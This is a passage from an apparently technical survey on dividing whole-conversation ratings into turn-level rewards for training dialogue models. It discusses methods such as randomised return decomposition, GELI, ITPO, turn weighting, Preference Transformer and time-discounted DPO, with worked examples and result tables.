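$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t).$$

Here $\Phi$ is any function of the history that equals zero at the start and after the end of the conversation. The added terms cancel when the turns are summed, so the total stays the same. The two splits differ by a $\Phi$ of −3.5 after an opening question. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a discounted version of this result, showing that exact totals for every possible sequence still leave $\Phi$ undetermined, but nothing else in situations that can arise. Comparing complete sequences instead of rating them leaves both $\Phi$ and a constant undetermined.

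Other kinds of data can narrow down how a conversation's rating should be divided among its turns. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between fragments of conversations would determine the rewards completely, given unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The fragments would have to include single exchanges and even empty fragments, so a judge might have to say whether one exchange is better than none. The proof also assumes that judges add up only the rewards within each fragment, whereas Knox and colleagues argue that people consider what is likely to come next.

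A more practical option is to combine conversation ratings, which constrain the history bonus, with comparisons of replies to the same history, which rank the replies. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources are less ambiguous together than either is alone if they leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. This is a further reason to collect judgements at both levels.

### What additivity assumes about preferences

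Using a sum also assumes something about what people want. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out which preferences a sum of rewards can represent. A sum requires an axiom called additivity, besides the usual conditions for expected utility. One consequence is that when some parts of a sequence are fixed, each open part can be improved on its own, without looking at the fixed parts. In the example this fails if the reward model is given only the kind of reply, because the best second reply depends on whether the chatbot has already asked a question.

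A weaker axiom, memorylessness, requires only that the past should not change how people rank possible futures from the same state. It leads to a different formula, in which each step has a reward $r_t$ and also a multiplier $m_t$ for the value of everything that follows:

$$u_t=r_t+m_t\,u_{t+1}.$$

Suppose a user catches the chatbot inventing a source, deducts 1 point, and afterwards gives its answers only half the credit they would otherwise earn. If those answers would have earned 4 points, the conversation's rating is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The user still prefers better answers to worse ones, so the preferences are memoryless, but adding up the points without the reduction would give 3.

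Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest including more of the past in the state when preferences don't fit. A language model that reads the whole transcript does this automatically. Additivity then restricts almost nothing, because any set of ratings can be written as a sum by giving the last reply the entire rating and every earlier reply zero. But that split doesn't help decide which earlier replies were good, and fitting the ratings doesn't determine which split is right. Showing the reward model too little of the history can produce definite but wrong values. A useful method therefore needs another reason to prefer one split to another.

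### Randomised return decomposition

Least squares is also expensive for long conversations, because the reward model has to score every turn before it can learn from a single rating. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, proposed scoring only a sample of the turns:

1. Take a rated conversation with $T$ turns and draw $K$ different turns at random.
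2. Score those turns, giving the reward model the history of each.
3. Add the scores and multiply by $T/K$ to estimate the total.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the squared gap between this estimate and the rating.

In symbols, with $I$ as the set of sampled turns, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{K}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{C,I}\Big[\Big(R(C)-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I} r_\theta(h_t,y_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

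The estimate is right on average, but individual samples miss, and squaring the misses adds a penalty. Ren and colleagues show that the new loss equals the ordinary one plus

$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\frac{T^2}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\mathrm{Var}_t\big(r_\theta(h_t,y_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the variance is taken over the turns of one conversation. The penalty is zero when every turn gets the same reward, so the method pulls towards an even split. For "clarify, answer" with rewards of 3.5 and 1.5, sampling one turn gives an estimate of either 7 or 3. Both miss the rating of 5 by 2, so this split has a loss of 4 although it adds up perfectly. An even split of 2.5 and 2.5 has a loss of zero.

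Ren and colleagues regard this preference for smooth rewards as an advantage, because there are far fewer ratings than steps and the preference rules out many odd solutions. They tested the method on simulated robots that moved for up to 1,000 steps and received only the total reward at the end. With 64 sampled steps, it generally beat earlier methods, and in most tasks it also beat a version without the penalty. But those totals really were sums of rewards for single steps. A robot running at a steady speed also earns its reward fairly evenly, whereas a single turn can determine a conversation's rating.

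### GELI: adding the listener's face

In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) applied this method to dialogue and added a second source of information, the listener's facial expressions. They called the result GELI, for global explicit and local implicit feedback. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes each. After each call, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

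A classifier looked at the listener's face after each utterance. The local target $f_t$ was 1 if the expression was positive and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on both signals at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GELI}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{K}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t-r_\theta(h_t,y_t))^2\big].$$

The reward model itself reads only text. It needs the video during training but can afterwards score a chatbot's replies without a camera.

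The reward models were trained on 500 conversations and tested on 50 others. Each was then used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model. Crowd workers read a dialogue history with replies from several systems and marked which replies met each of eight criteria, two of which are in the table.

| Reward model trained on | Squared error in the overall rating | Extra reward when the listener looked pleased | Replies likely to please the user | Would talk to this chatbot again |
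|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training (original Llama 2) | – | – | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| Overall ratings only | 172 | 0.007 | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| Faces only | 1,546 | 0.256 | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Both (GELI) | 177 | 0.063 | 44.3% | 41.7% |

The model trained only on overall ratings predicted them best but produced the worst chatbot, which scored below the original Llama 2 on all eight criteria. Lee and colleagues found that the model's rewards hardly varied from turn to turn and were often close to the average. The variance penalty would produce this pattern, because it multiplies the variance by about 640 when 32 of 160 turns are sampled. A policy can learn little from rewards that barely change with what it writes.

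Adding data on facial expressions greatly improved the chatbot, though the error in predicting the overall rating hardly changed, going from 172 to 177. An overall rating can be divided among the turns in many ways, and the facial expressions helped to choose one. The reward model still predicted how people felt only moderately well, since guessing the average rating every time would have given an error of 245.

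The human evaluation also doesn't show that a whole conversation with the new chatbot would leave people feeling better, which is what the ratings measured, because workers judged only single replies to an existing history. The replies that people had given in the calls scored only 16.3% for pleasing the user, probably because many were fillers such as "uh huh" that are natural in speech but dull to read. Lee and colleagues also trained each system only once.

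In text chats, other signals can replace facial expressions. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) assigns credit using both the user's next message and the final result. *EIBench* (2026) uses changes in a simulated user's emotional state after each reply. These signals have their own bias, because a reply can cheer up the user without bringing the conversation closer to a good result.

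### A language model divides the rating

The successor to GELI, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), replaces the hand-made rule about faces with a language model. The researchers give OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the listener's overall rating, and prompt it to give each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero score so that the scores add up to the rating. In one version, they also give it written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and expressions. They then train a small text-only reward model to predict these scores and use it to train Llama 2 as before.

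The language model can use its general knowledge of conversations to choose among the many ways of dividing a conversation's rating among its turns. In one call, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The version without the descriptions scores this question as neutral or mildly positive, but the version with them scores it as clearly negative, perhaps because the listener seemed uncomfortable.

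The new reward models predicted the overall rating with errors of 24 to 25, compared with 177 for GELI. This is weak evidence that they credited the right turns, since every split in the earlier example also had the right total. The new models did worse than GELI on the facial measure. Their extra reward for utterances that pleased the listener was 0.012 with descriptions of faces and −0.001 without them, compared with 0.063 for GELI. GELI trained directly on that signal, so the comparison favours it. Still, the descriptions had little influence on the final rewards.

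Crowd workers compared the chatbots on three sets of dialogues:

- **CANDOR.** The version with descriptions scored 23.3% for pleasing the user, against 25.7% for GELI and 22.0% for the original Llama 2. On willingness to talk to the chatbot again, the figures were 21.3%, 23.3% and 16.3%. The new versions did better than GELI on whether replies were sensible, specific and fluent.
- **SODA, a set of synthetic social dialogues.** GELI and the version with descriptions were within about 1.5 points of each other on all nine criteria.
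- **ESConv, a set of emotional support conversations.** Workers would talk again to the version with descriptions in 39.9% of cases, against 31.1% for GELI and 17.1% for Llama 2. But they found only 77% of its replies sensible, against 92% for each of the other two.

The language model thus did about as well as the hand-made rule on ordinary conversation, and nobody had to design a rule for it. GELI's lead over Llama 2 in pleasing the user shrank from about 18 points in the first study to 4 in the second. The second study used different samples and more competing systems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the first result may have been too optimistic. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* also warns that small changes in the prompt can alter the scores considerably. A developer could divide the same ratings using several prompts and distrust any turn's score that varies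 between them.

### ITPO: rewards from a model of good conversations

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, obtain turn rewards without faces or a judge that reads each turn. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ on the results of conversations and compares it with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A reply earns a positive reward if the trained model considers it more likely than the reference model does:

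$$\rho_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}.$$

If the trained model gives a reply twice the probability, for example, its reward is $\beta\ln 2$, or about 0.69$\beta$. The method adds up the rewards for all the turns and passes the total through the logistic function to predict the result $R$, which lies between 0 and 1. Training minimises the log loss of that prediction:

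$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-R\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t\rho_t\Big)-(1-R)\log\Big(1-\sigma\Big(\sum_t\rho_t\Big)\Big).$$

Earlier methods of this kind gave a separate reward to every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step. In the tutoring task, token rewards kept fluctuating during training, even for words such as "please". The ranking of turns by the sum of their token rewards settled much sooner.

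The loss still assumes that turn rewards add up, so its derivative with respect to any turn's reward is $\sigma(\sum_t\rho_t)-R$, which is the same for every turn in the conversation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, criticises implicit reward models for giving a step that ruined the result the same gradient as one that helped. The model can learn to tell harmful replies from helpful ones only if similar replies also appear in conversations with different results.

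#### Why normalise the rewards?

Wang and colleagues found that the scale of the implicit rewards drifted during training, even on a fixed set of conversations. A rise in a turn's reward could therefore mean a better reply or just a change of scale. Their normalised version turns the implicit rewards into shares of the actual result:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\rho_t/\eta}}{\sum_{j}e^{\rho_j/\eta}},\qquad \tilde r_t=w_t R.$$

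These shares are one kind of learned turn weight. Suppose three turns have implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the result is 0.8 and $\eta=1$. The shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the turns receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small $\eta$ would give nearly all of the result to the turn with the highest implicit reward, and a very large one would divide it nearly evenly.

Normalisation keeps the total fixed but doesn't entirely remove the effect of drift. If all three implicit rewards doubled, the total would still be 0.8, but the first turn's share would rise to 87%. The formula also can't give a turn a negative reward, so a harmful turn in a successful conversation gets a small positive one. If the result is 0, every turn gets 0, and the rewards don't show which turn caused the failure.

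#### Results on three tasks

The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and a larger model simulated the user. Conversations had at most five or six turns. In maths tutoring, a simulated student revealed a problem bit by bit, and the score was the accuracy of the final answer. In document writing, the score was the overlap between the finished text and a hidden target (BLEU). In medical recommendation, a language model scored the diagnosis. The table shows results for one training algorithm, RLOO, which compares each conversation with others that began from the same prompt.

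| How the result was divided | Maths | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Implicit rewards for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Normalised ITPO came first on all three tasks. The random shares serve as a control, showing that merely dividing the result brings little or no benefit. Without normalisation, ITPO did not change maths accuracy. But with another algorithm, GRPO, normalisation lowered the writing score from 44.6 to 42.8.

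Wang and colleagues report a 34% improvement in maths over the undivided result, measured by a score that also penalises long replies. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and shorter replies account for more than half of the 7.5-point gain in the combined score. Every user was simulated, so the results don't show that people would notice the difference.

#### The check against experts

To check whether the rewards made sense, three experts examined 32 conversations from the experiments and agreed on the best and worst turn in each, making 64 choices in total. ITPO's highest and lowest rewards matched 47 of these choices, and those of the normalised version matched 48. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, while random selection would match about 16.

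The implicit rewards clearly contain information about the quality of turns, even though nobody labelled individual turns. The near tie between the two versions is expected, because converting rewards into shares doesn't change their order. The sample is small. With 64 independent decisions, a score of 48 would be compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 84%.

The experts chose turns by the quality of the reply, which may differ from its effect on the result. A polite, accurate answer to the wrong question might look fine but still lead to a poor result. Gemini's score suggests that a strong language model could divide the result among turns better than ITPO did. The training experiment doesn't settle this, because the language model it used for dividing the result was Qwen2.5-14B, which is much weaker.

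### How to test a split

Changing a turn and measuring the effect on the final rating is a better test of a split than predicting the ratings of new conversations, because a split can produce the right totals while crediting the wrong turns. A developer stops a conversation just before the turn, generates several replies to the same history, and continues the conversation from each reply to the end several times. The average final rating after a reply estimates its action value. If the policy will be trained on each reply's reward separately, the rewards should rank the replies in the same order as these averages. If the policy will maximise the total reward, the developer should instead compare the averages with each reply's reward plus the predicted rewards for the rest of the conversation.

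In the clarify-and-answer example, conversations that open with a question and continue with an answer have an average rating of 5, while those with two answers average 3. The least-squares fit with fixed values fails here because it ranks opening with an answer above opening with a question.

*RTPO* (2026) reruns conversations during training. It generates alternative replies from a shared history, runs each to the end, and credits each reply with its estimated value minus the average for that history. The paper notes that a strong reply can still get a result of zero if the policy makes a mistake later. Developers should therefore repeat the reruns after the policy has changed substantially.

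Reruns that branch at every turn quickly require too much computation. *MICA* (2026), which deals with emotional support dialogues, rejects them for training because the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With three replies at each of six turns, a full tree has 729 endings. Checking the turns one at a time takes only 240 conversations, with twenty continuations of the original reply and twenty of a replacement at each turn. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, each comparison is accurate to within about 0.6 points, which is enough to find a turn that made a large difference.

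Reruns generally require a simulated user, since a real person can't have the same conversation many times. Without a good simulator, a developer can ask people to rate the conversation up to each turn. If the rating is 2 after the third turn and 4 after the fourth, the fourth turn added 2 points, provided that people rate only what has happened so far and not what they expect to happen next.

In an even easier check, the developer inserts a false statement at the second turn of a good conversation and has the chatbot correct it two turns later. The reward should fall at the second turn. If it falls only at the end, the reward model has probably learned to base its score for the whole transcript on the last reply, and its scores for earlier replies are a poor guide for training.

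## Weighting turns and judgements

A plain sum of turn rewards gives every turn the same weight in the conversation's score. A plain sum of losses gives every recorded judgement the same weight in training. A developer can change either of these, with different effects:

$$G_w(C)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,r(h_t,y_t),\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i v_i\log\sigma(m_i).$$

Here $w_t$ is a turn weight, $v_i$ is a sample weight, and $m_i$ is the predicted margin in favour of the judge's choice in judgement $i$.

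In the first turn of the refund example, eight of ten judges preferred A's reply, which gives a margin of 1.39. A turn weight of 0.25 cuts the turn's contribution to the conversation's margin to 0.35. A sample weight of 0.25 on all ten votes leaves the best-fitting margin at 1.39, because A still has 80% of the total weight. It only reduces the votes' influence on parameters that the model also uses for other comparisons. Turn weights should therefore reflect what people value in a conversation, and sample weights should reflect how relevant or trustworthy each judgement is.

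### Turn weights

#### Sums, averages and discounts

Equal weights can mean a weight of 1 for every turn, which gives a sum, or $1/T$, which gives an average. Averaging removes the problem with conversations of different lengths, because adding a constant to every turn reward shifts every average by that constant. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) averages turn rewards over each dialogue. *CM2* (2026), on training models to use tools over several turns, also averages over turns, but first scores each turn against a checklist whose weights add up to 1. A turn with ten requirements then counts as much as a turn with one. If the ten are equally important, missing one of them lowers the turn's score a tenth as much as missing the only requirement of a simpler turn.

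An average can fall even when a conversation continues usefully. If one reply scores 4 and the next scores 3, the average is 3.5, so the chatbot would have scored better by stopping after the first. Averaging also shrinks the margins between conversations. In the refund example, the turn margins are 1.386, 0.405 and −2.197. Their sum is −0.41, which gives A a 40% chance of being preferred, while their average is −0.14, which gives 47%. A developer who uses averages has to rescale them before reading them as probabilities.

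Discounting makes the weights rise or fall steadily with position:

$$w_t=\gamma^{\,t-1}\ \text{(early turns count more)},\qquad w_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\ \text{(late turns count more)},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Reinforcement learning normally uses the first form, on the assumption that a reward now is worth more than the same reward later. The second form would suit judges who remember the end of a dialogue best. With $\gamma=0.5$, switching from one form to the other reverses the prediction for the refund example.

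| Turn weights | Weighted margin for A | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1 | −1.65 | 0.16 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Votes on the whole conversations | −0.85 | 0.30 |

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) derives a discount that favours early steps. Its method, DMPO, compares whole sequences of actions and trains the policy on them without a separate reward model. Numbering the steps from 0 to $T-1$, it weights each action by

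$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

An early action gets more weight because its probability also affects the chance of reaching every later step, so the formula counts that probability again at each of those steps. For three steps and $\gamma=0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, they tend to 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so they remain unequal.

The researchers tested DMPO on simulated shopping, science and household tasks. When the losing sequences included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO generally beat the ordinary single-turn loss. It raised the average shopping reward for one model from 0.641 to 0.666, but did worse on familiar household tasks with both models. In the shopping task, a small $\gamma$ worked best with the faulty sequences, and a larger one worked best after the researchers removed them. The best discount therefore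 depended on how noisy the later steps were, which isn't evidence that people care more about the beginning of a conversation.

In their chatbot comparison, Smith and colleagues combined turns differently, giving the opening greeting a weight of zero and trying three ways of counting the rest. If a chatbot wins $x$ turns and loses $y$, its score is $x/(x+y)$ under a linear count, $x^2/(x^2+y^2)$ under a squared count, and 1 or 0 under a winner-takes-all count. The chatbot trained on dialogue scored 84%, 88% and 93% respectively for sounding human. Counts that favour the winner more strongly help to establish which chatbot is better, which was the purpose, but they predict poorly how people will vote on a conversation. In the refund example, A won two turns out of three, so it would score 67%, 80% and 100%, although only 30% of judges preferred it.

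#### Weights set by hand

A developer can also choose the weights directly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, compare 17 chatbots in simulated conversations of up to ten turns. A language model scores every reply for empathy, fit with the user's persona and human-like interaction. The first two turns each get a weight of $\alpha$, and the others share the rest:

$$w_1=w_2=\alpha,\qquad w_t=\frac{1-2\alpha}{T-2}\quad\text{for } t\ge 3.$$

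The main results use $\alpha=0.10$, so each turn in a ten-turn conversation has a weight of 0.10, the same as under equal weighting. The scheme reduces the early weights only in shorter conversations, which occur when the simulated user reports twice in a row that the goal has been achieved. With five turns, the first two have a weight of 0.10 each and the other three about 0.27 each.

The justification for this is weak. Gong and colleagues cite research suggesting that early turns disproportionately influence perceived quality, which would be a reason to give them more weight. They also found that 16 of the 17 chatbots showed less empathy in the first two turns than later. But a low score doesn't show that a turn matters less to the user, and a chatbot that shows little empathy at first may deserve a lower score.

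Gong and colleagues tested the scheme with $\alpha$ set to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. In ten-turn conversations, the lowest value gives each later turn 2.25 times the weight of an early one, while the highest gives each early turn about 1.7 times the weight of a later one. As $\alpha$ rose, Claude Opus 4.7's empathy score on one set of personas fell from 75.2 to 74.2 to 73.2 out of 100. Gong and colleagues reported that no chatbot changed rank, although their detailed scores include some tiny swaps. For example, Gemma 4 31B led Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.2 points at the lowest value and trailed by 0.2 at the highest, differences far too small to matter.

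The rankings were likely to be stable because going from 0.05 to 0.15 shifts only a fifth of the total weight, and nearly all the chatbots had the same kind of gap between early and late turns. But a reward model has to compare individual conversations, where the gaps can go in opposite directions, as they do in the refund example. The test also doesn't show which weights match people's overall ratings, because language models played the users and did the scoring.

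Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, use a weighted sum for a different purpose. Their system works out a user's preferences turn by turn and stores them in a profile. At each turn, a judge model checks the inferred preference against the correct one for completeness, informativeness, consistency and the absence of invented details. The training reward is

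$$R_{\text{final}}=\omega_1R_1+\omega_2R_2+\dots+\omega_jR_j.$$

These rewards are for understanding the user, but a user may be satisfied by a reply based on an incomplete profile. Each inference also builds on the previous ones, so an early mistake can lower several later rewards, and equal weights would then penalise it more than once. The system identified preferences correctly in 87.5% of cases on the ALOE benchmark, against 78.4% for the best alternative, but this compares complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

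#### Fitting weights to conversation judgements

The refund table suggests a better procedure, which is to choose the weights that best predict how people judge whole conversations. Suppose a developer has many pairs of conversations. For pair $k$, the developer knows the margin $m_{kt}$ at each turn and the share $s_k$ of judges who preferred the first conversation. The weights should minimise

$$-\sum_k\Big[s_k\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t m_{kt}\Big)+(1-s_k)\log\Big(1-\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t m_{kt}\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

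This is ordinary logistic regression with the turn margins as inputs. It needs many pairs. In the refund example alone, all of these weights reproduce the observed 30%:

- 0.73, 0.85 and 1, which is a mild discount with $\gamma=0.85$
- 1, 1 and 1.2, which adds a little weight to the last turn
- 2.09 for every turn, which treats the turns equally but makes the overall verdict more decisive

A second pair that differed only at the first turn, with a margin of 1, would help distinguish the three schemes, which predict 67%, 73% and 89% for it. More votes on the original pair would not help. Ten votes are too few to reject even the schemes whose predictions don't match the observed votes, because three votes out of ten are only about 1.5 times as likely under equal weights as under weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

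The margins have to come from comparisons that include the different histories. A reward model trained only on replies to the same history can't supply them, because of the history bonus. The margin at turn 3 also reflects A's earlier failure to ask where the user bought the ticket, so a higher weight on turn 3 increases the penalty for that failure.

With limited data, it makes sense to start from equal weights and let the data pull them away. Chu and colleagues used a formula of this kind to predict users' ratings of conversations with a human search assistant:

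$$w_t=\lambda\,\frac{e^{a(t-\tau)^2}}{\sum_{u}e^{a(u-\tau)^2}}+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{T}.$$

When $\lambda=0$, the weights are equal. Otherwise, a negative $a$ gives more weight to turns near position $\tau$, and a positive $a$ gives more weight to turns far from it. The task was to identify which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. Predictions improved when early turns had more weight, and weighting by position helped more than weighting by reply length or turn rating. As a control, the researchers put a random feature into the same formula, and it helped less than any of the real ones.

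Smith and colleagues and Siro and colleagues found the opposite, with later turns counting for more. The conversations differ enough to explain this. Smith and colleagues' chats all began with a greeting. Chu and colleagues' users began with a real question, and even their satisfying conversations had only about three replies on average, so the first reply probably contained much of the answer. A developer who copied the weights from one kind of conversation could easily make predictions worse for the other.

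#### Values that depend on earlier turns

Turn weights can't represent every way turns interact. Suppose sending a refund form is worth 3 if the user has told the chatbot where they bought the ticket and −1 if the chatbot has guessed. A position weight multiplies the form's value by the same number in both cases, so it can't make the form worth 3 in one and −1 in the other.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, handle such cases with a hidden state, a set of numbers that the model updates as it goes along. With $x_t$ for the user's message and $z_t$ for the hidden state, a version for dialogue is

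$$z_t=\delta(z_{t-1},x_t,y_t),\qquad G(C)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t,z_t).$$

The function $\delta$ computes the new state from the old one and the latest turn. In the refund example, the state would record whether the chatbot knows where the ticket came from. It could also describe the judge, for example how much patience they have left. The model learns $\delta$ and $r$ by least squares from ratings of whole sequences.

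The researchers tested this with agents that move around a simple map. In one task, reaching a treasure earns points only if the agent has already collected a key. In another, standing in the treasure area costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step afterwards. In both tasks, the reward depends on more than the agent's current position. The models used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a summary of past inputs forward, and accurately reconstructed the rewards and hidden states. The policy then received the hidden state along with the reward, which included information such as whether the agent had the key.

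Early and colleagues tried the equivalent of scoring a dialogue turn by subtracting a model's rating of the unfinished transcript before the turn from its rating after it. This often gave poor rewards, probably because training had only corrected the final total. Having the network predict each reward and then adding them up worked better. All the ratings came from formulas, so the experiments don't show how well a hidden state captures a real person's mood or patience.

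An explicit hidden state is mainly useful when the reward model receives only the latest turns instead of the whole transcript, or when the developer wants to inspect what the model is tracking.

#### Weights that depend on the whole conversation

People may also change how much they care about a turn after seeing what follows. A small inaccuracy in the second reply becomes important if the user later acts on it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, proposed a model for such cases, though they built it for simulated robots and not for dialogue. The reward $\hat r_t$ for a step depends on everything up to that step, and its weight $w_t$ depends on the entire sequence:

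$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w^{A}_t\hat r^{A}_t-\sum_t w^{B}_t\hat r^{B}_t\Big),\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\text{attention}_{i\to t}.$$

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses attention to set how much each position in a sequence draws on itself and the others. In a two-step sequence, the first position might divide its attention 80% to 20% between the two steps, and the second 40% to 60%. Averaging these shares gives the steps weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The network learns the weights and the rewards together from people's choices between sequences, so nobody has to label the important steps.

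The table compares policies trained on the true reward for the task with policies trained on three kinds of reward model, all fitted to the same human preferences.

| Task | Equal weights, no memory | Hidden state (LSTM) | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

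The Preference Transformer had the best average of the learned models on all three kinds of task, and its gain was by far the largest in the mazes. On the robot-arm tasks, the hidden-state model did worse than the simplest model, so memory doesn't always help when people make the judgements.

The weights also create a problem for training the policy, because they depend on later steps that haven't happened when the policy acts. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone. Suppose one reply has a reward of 2 and a weight of 0.1, and another has a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.9. The second contributes more to the predicted preference (0.9 against 0.2), but the policy would learn to value the first twice as much. The robots learned well anyway, but a dialogue developer should check that the unweighted rewards still rank finished conversations correctly.

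In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) object that this approach ties the reward model to one architecture. They take the weights from a separate network that predicts what will happen next, assuming that the steps most useful for prediction are also the ones people notice. If the weights for three steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the reward model predicts a total of 4, the training loss pulls the steps' rewards towards 2, 1.2 and 0.8. In simulated control tasks with hand-written target rewards, the method reached an 80% success rate with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed.

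The theory fits dialogue less well. A change of subject helps to predict the rest of a conversation but may not affect anyone's opinion of it, while an insulting remark may affect opinions without helping to predict what follows. Bodigutla and colleagues' network for predicting Alexa ratings also learned attention weights, but it combined the weighted turn ratings with a separate representation of the whole dialogue. The weights therefore explain only part of the predicted rating and are not enough to show how important each turn was to the user.

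### Sample weights

Without deliberate weighting, long conversations count for more than short ones. If judges compare replies at every turn, a twelve-turn conversation adds twelve times as many terms to the loss as a single exchange. Long conversations often come from users who are still trying to get a problem fixed, so those users' preferences can dominate. Weighting each comparison by $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of turns in its conversation, gives every conversation the same total weight. The better choice depends on whether the developer cares about the average conversation or the average reply.

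#### Older judgements

Preferences can drift over months or years as facts, fashions or the user population change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, begin with a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend on the date. If a judge preferred $y_i$ to $y_i'$ at time $d_i$, the model is

$$P(y_i\succ y_i'\mid x_i,d_i)=\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i,d_i)-r(x_i,y_i',d_i)\big).$$

The developer wants the scores for the present time $D$, but the judgements come from the past. Using the present scores for all of them is a harmless approximation for recent judgements and a worse one for old judgements. Son and colleagues therefore multiply each log loss by a factor that shrinks with age:

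$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,D-d_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i,D)-r(x_i,y_i',D)\big).$$

A developer can train a reward model on this loss directly. Son and colleagues skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For the usual objective with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best policy $\pi$ and the reward satisfy

$$r(x,y,D)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

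The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two replies to the same prompt are subtracted. Non-stationary DPO is what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,D-d_i-1}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

The newest judgements, from time $D-1$, have a weight of 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a judgement 20 steps older has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If a step is a week, judgements a year older than the newest have a weight of about 0.07.

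Discounting reduces the influence of old preferences without removing it. Suppose that 80 of 100 judges preferred A twenty steps ago and 30 of 100 prefer it now. Unweighted training learns a 55% preference for A. Discounting with $\gamma=0.95$ lowers this to 43%, still well above the current 30%. If preferences haven't changed, discounting only wastes data. With the same $\gamma$, a hundred equal batches of judgements give an average about as precise as 39 unweighted batches would.

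##### Experiments with artificial drift

Son and colleagues created the drift so that they would know the correct answer. In a small mathematical test, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. Discounting beat ordinary DPO and kept accuracy above 80% for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. Discarding everything older than 33 steps eventually worked about as well but took longer to train.

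They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three datasets:

- **Survey opinions** moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy on the final opinions was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it.
- **General preferences** switched suddenly from those of one reward model to those of another. The later the switch came, and the more pairs it affected, the more discounting helped.
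- **Preferences about risky requests** changed from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. When the change was gradual, discounting raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

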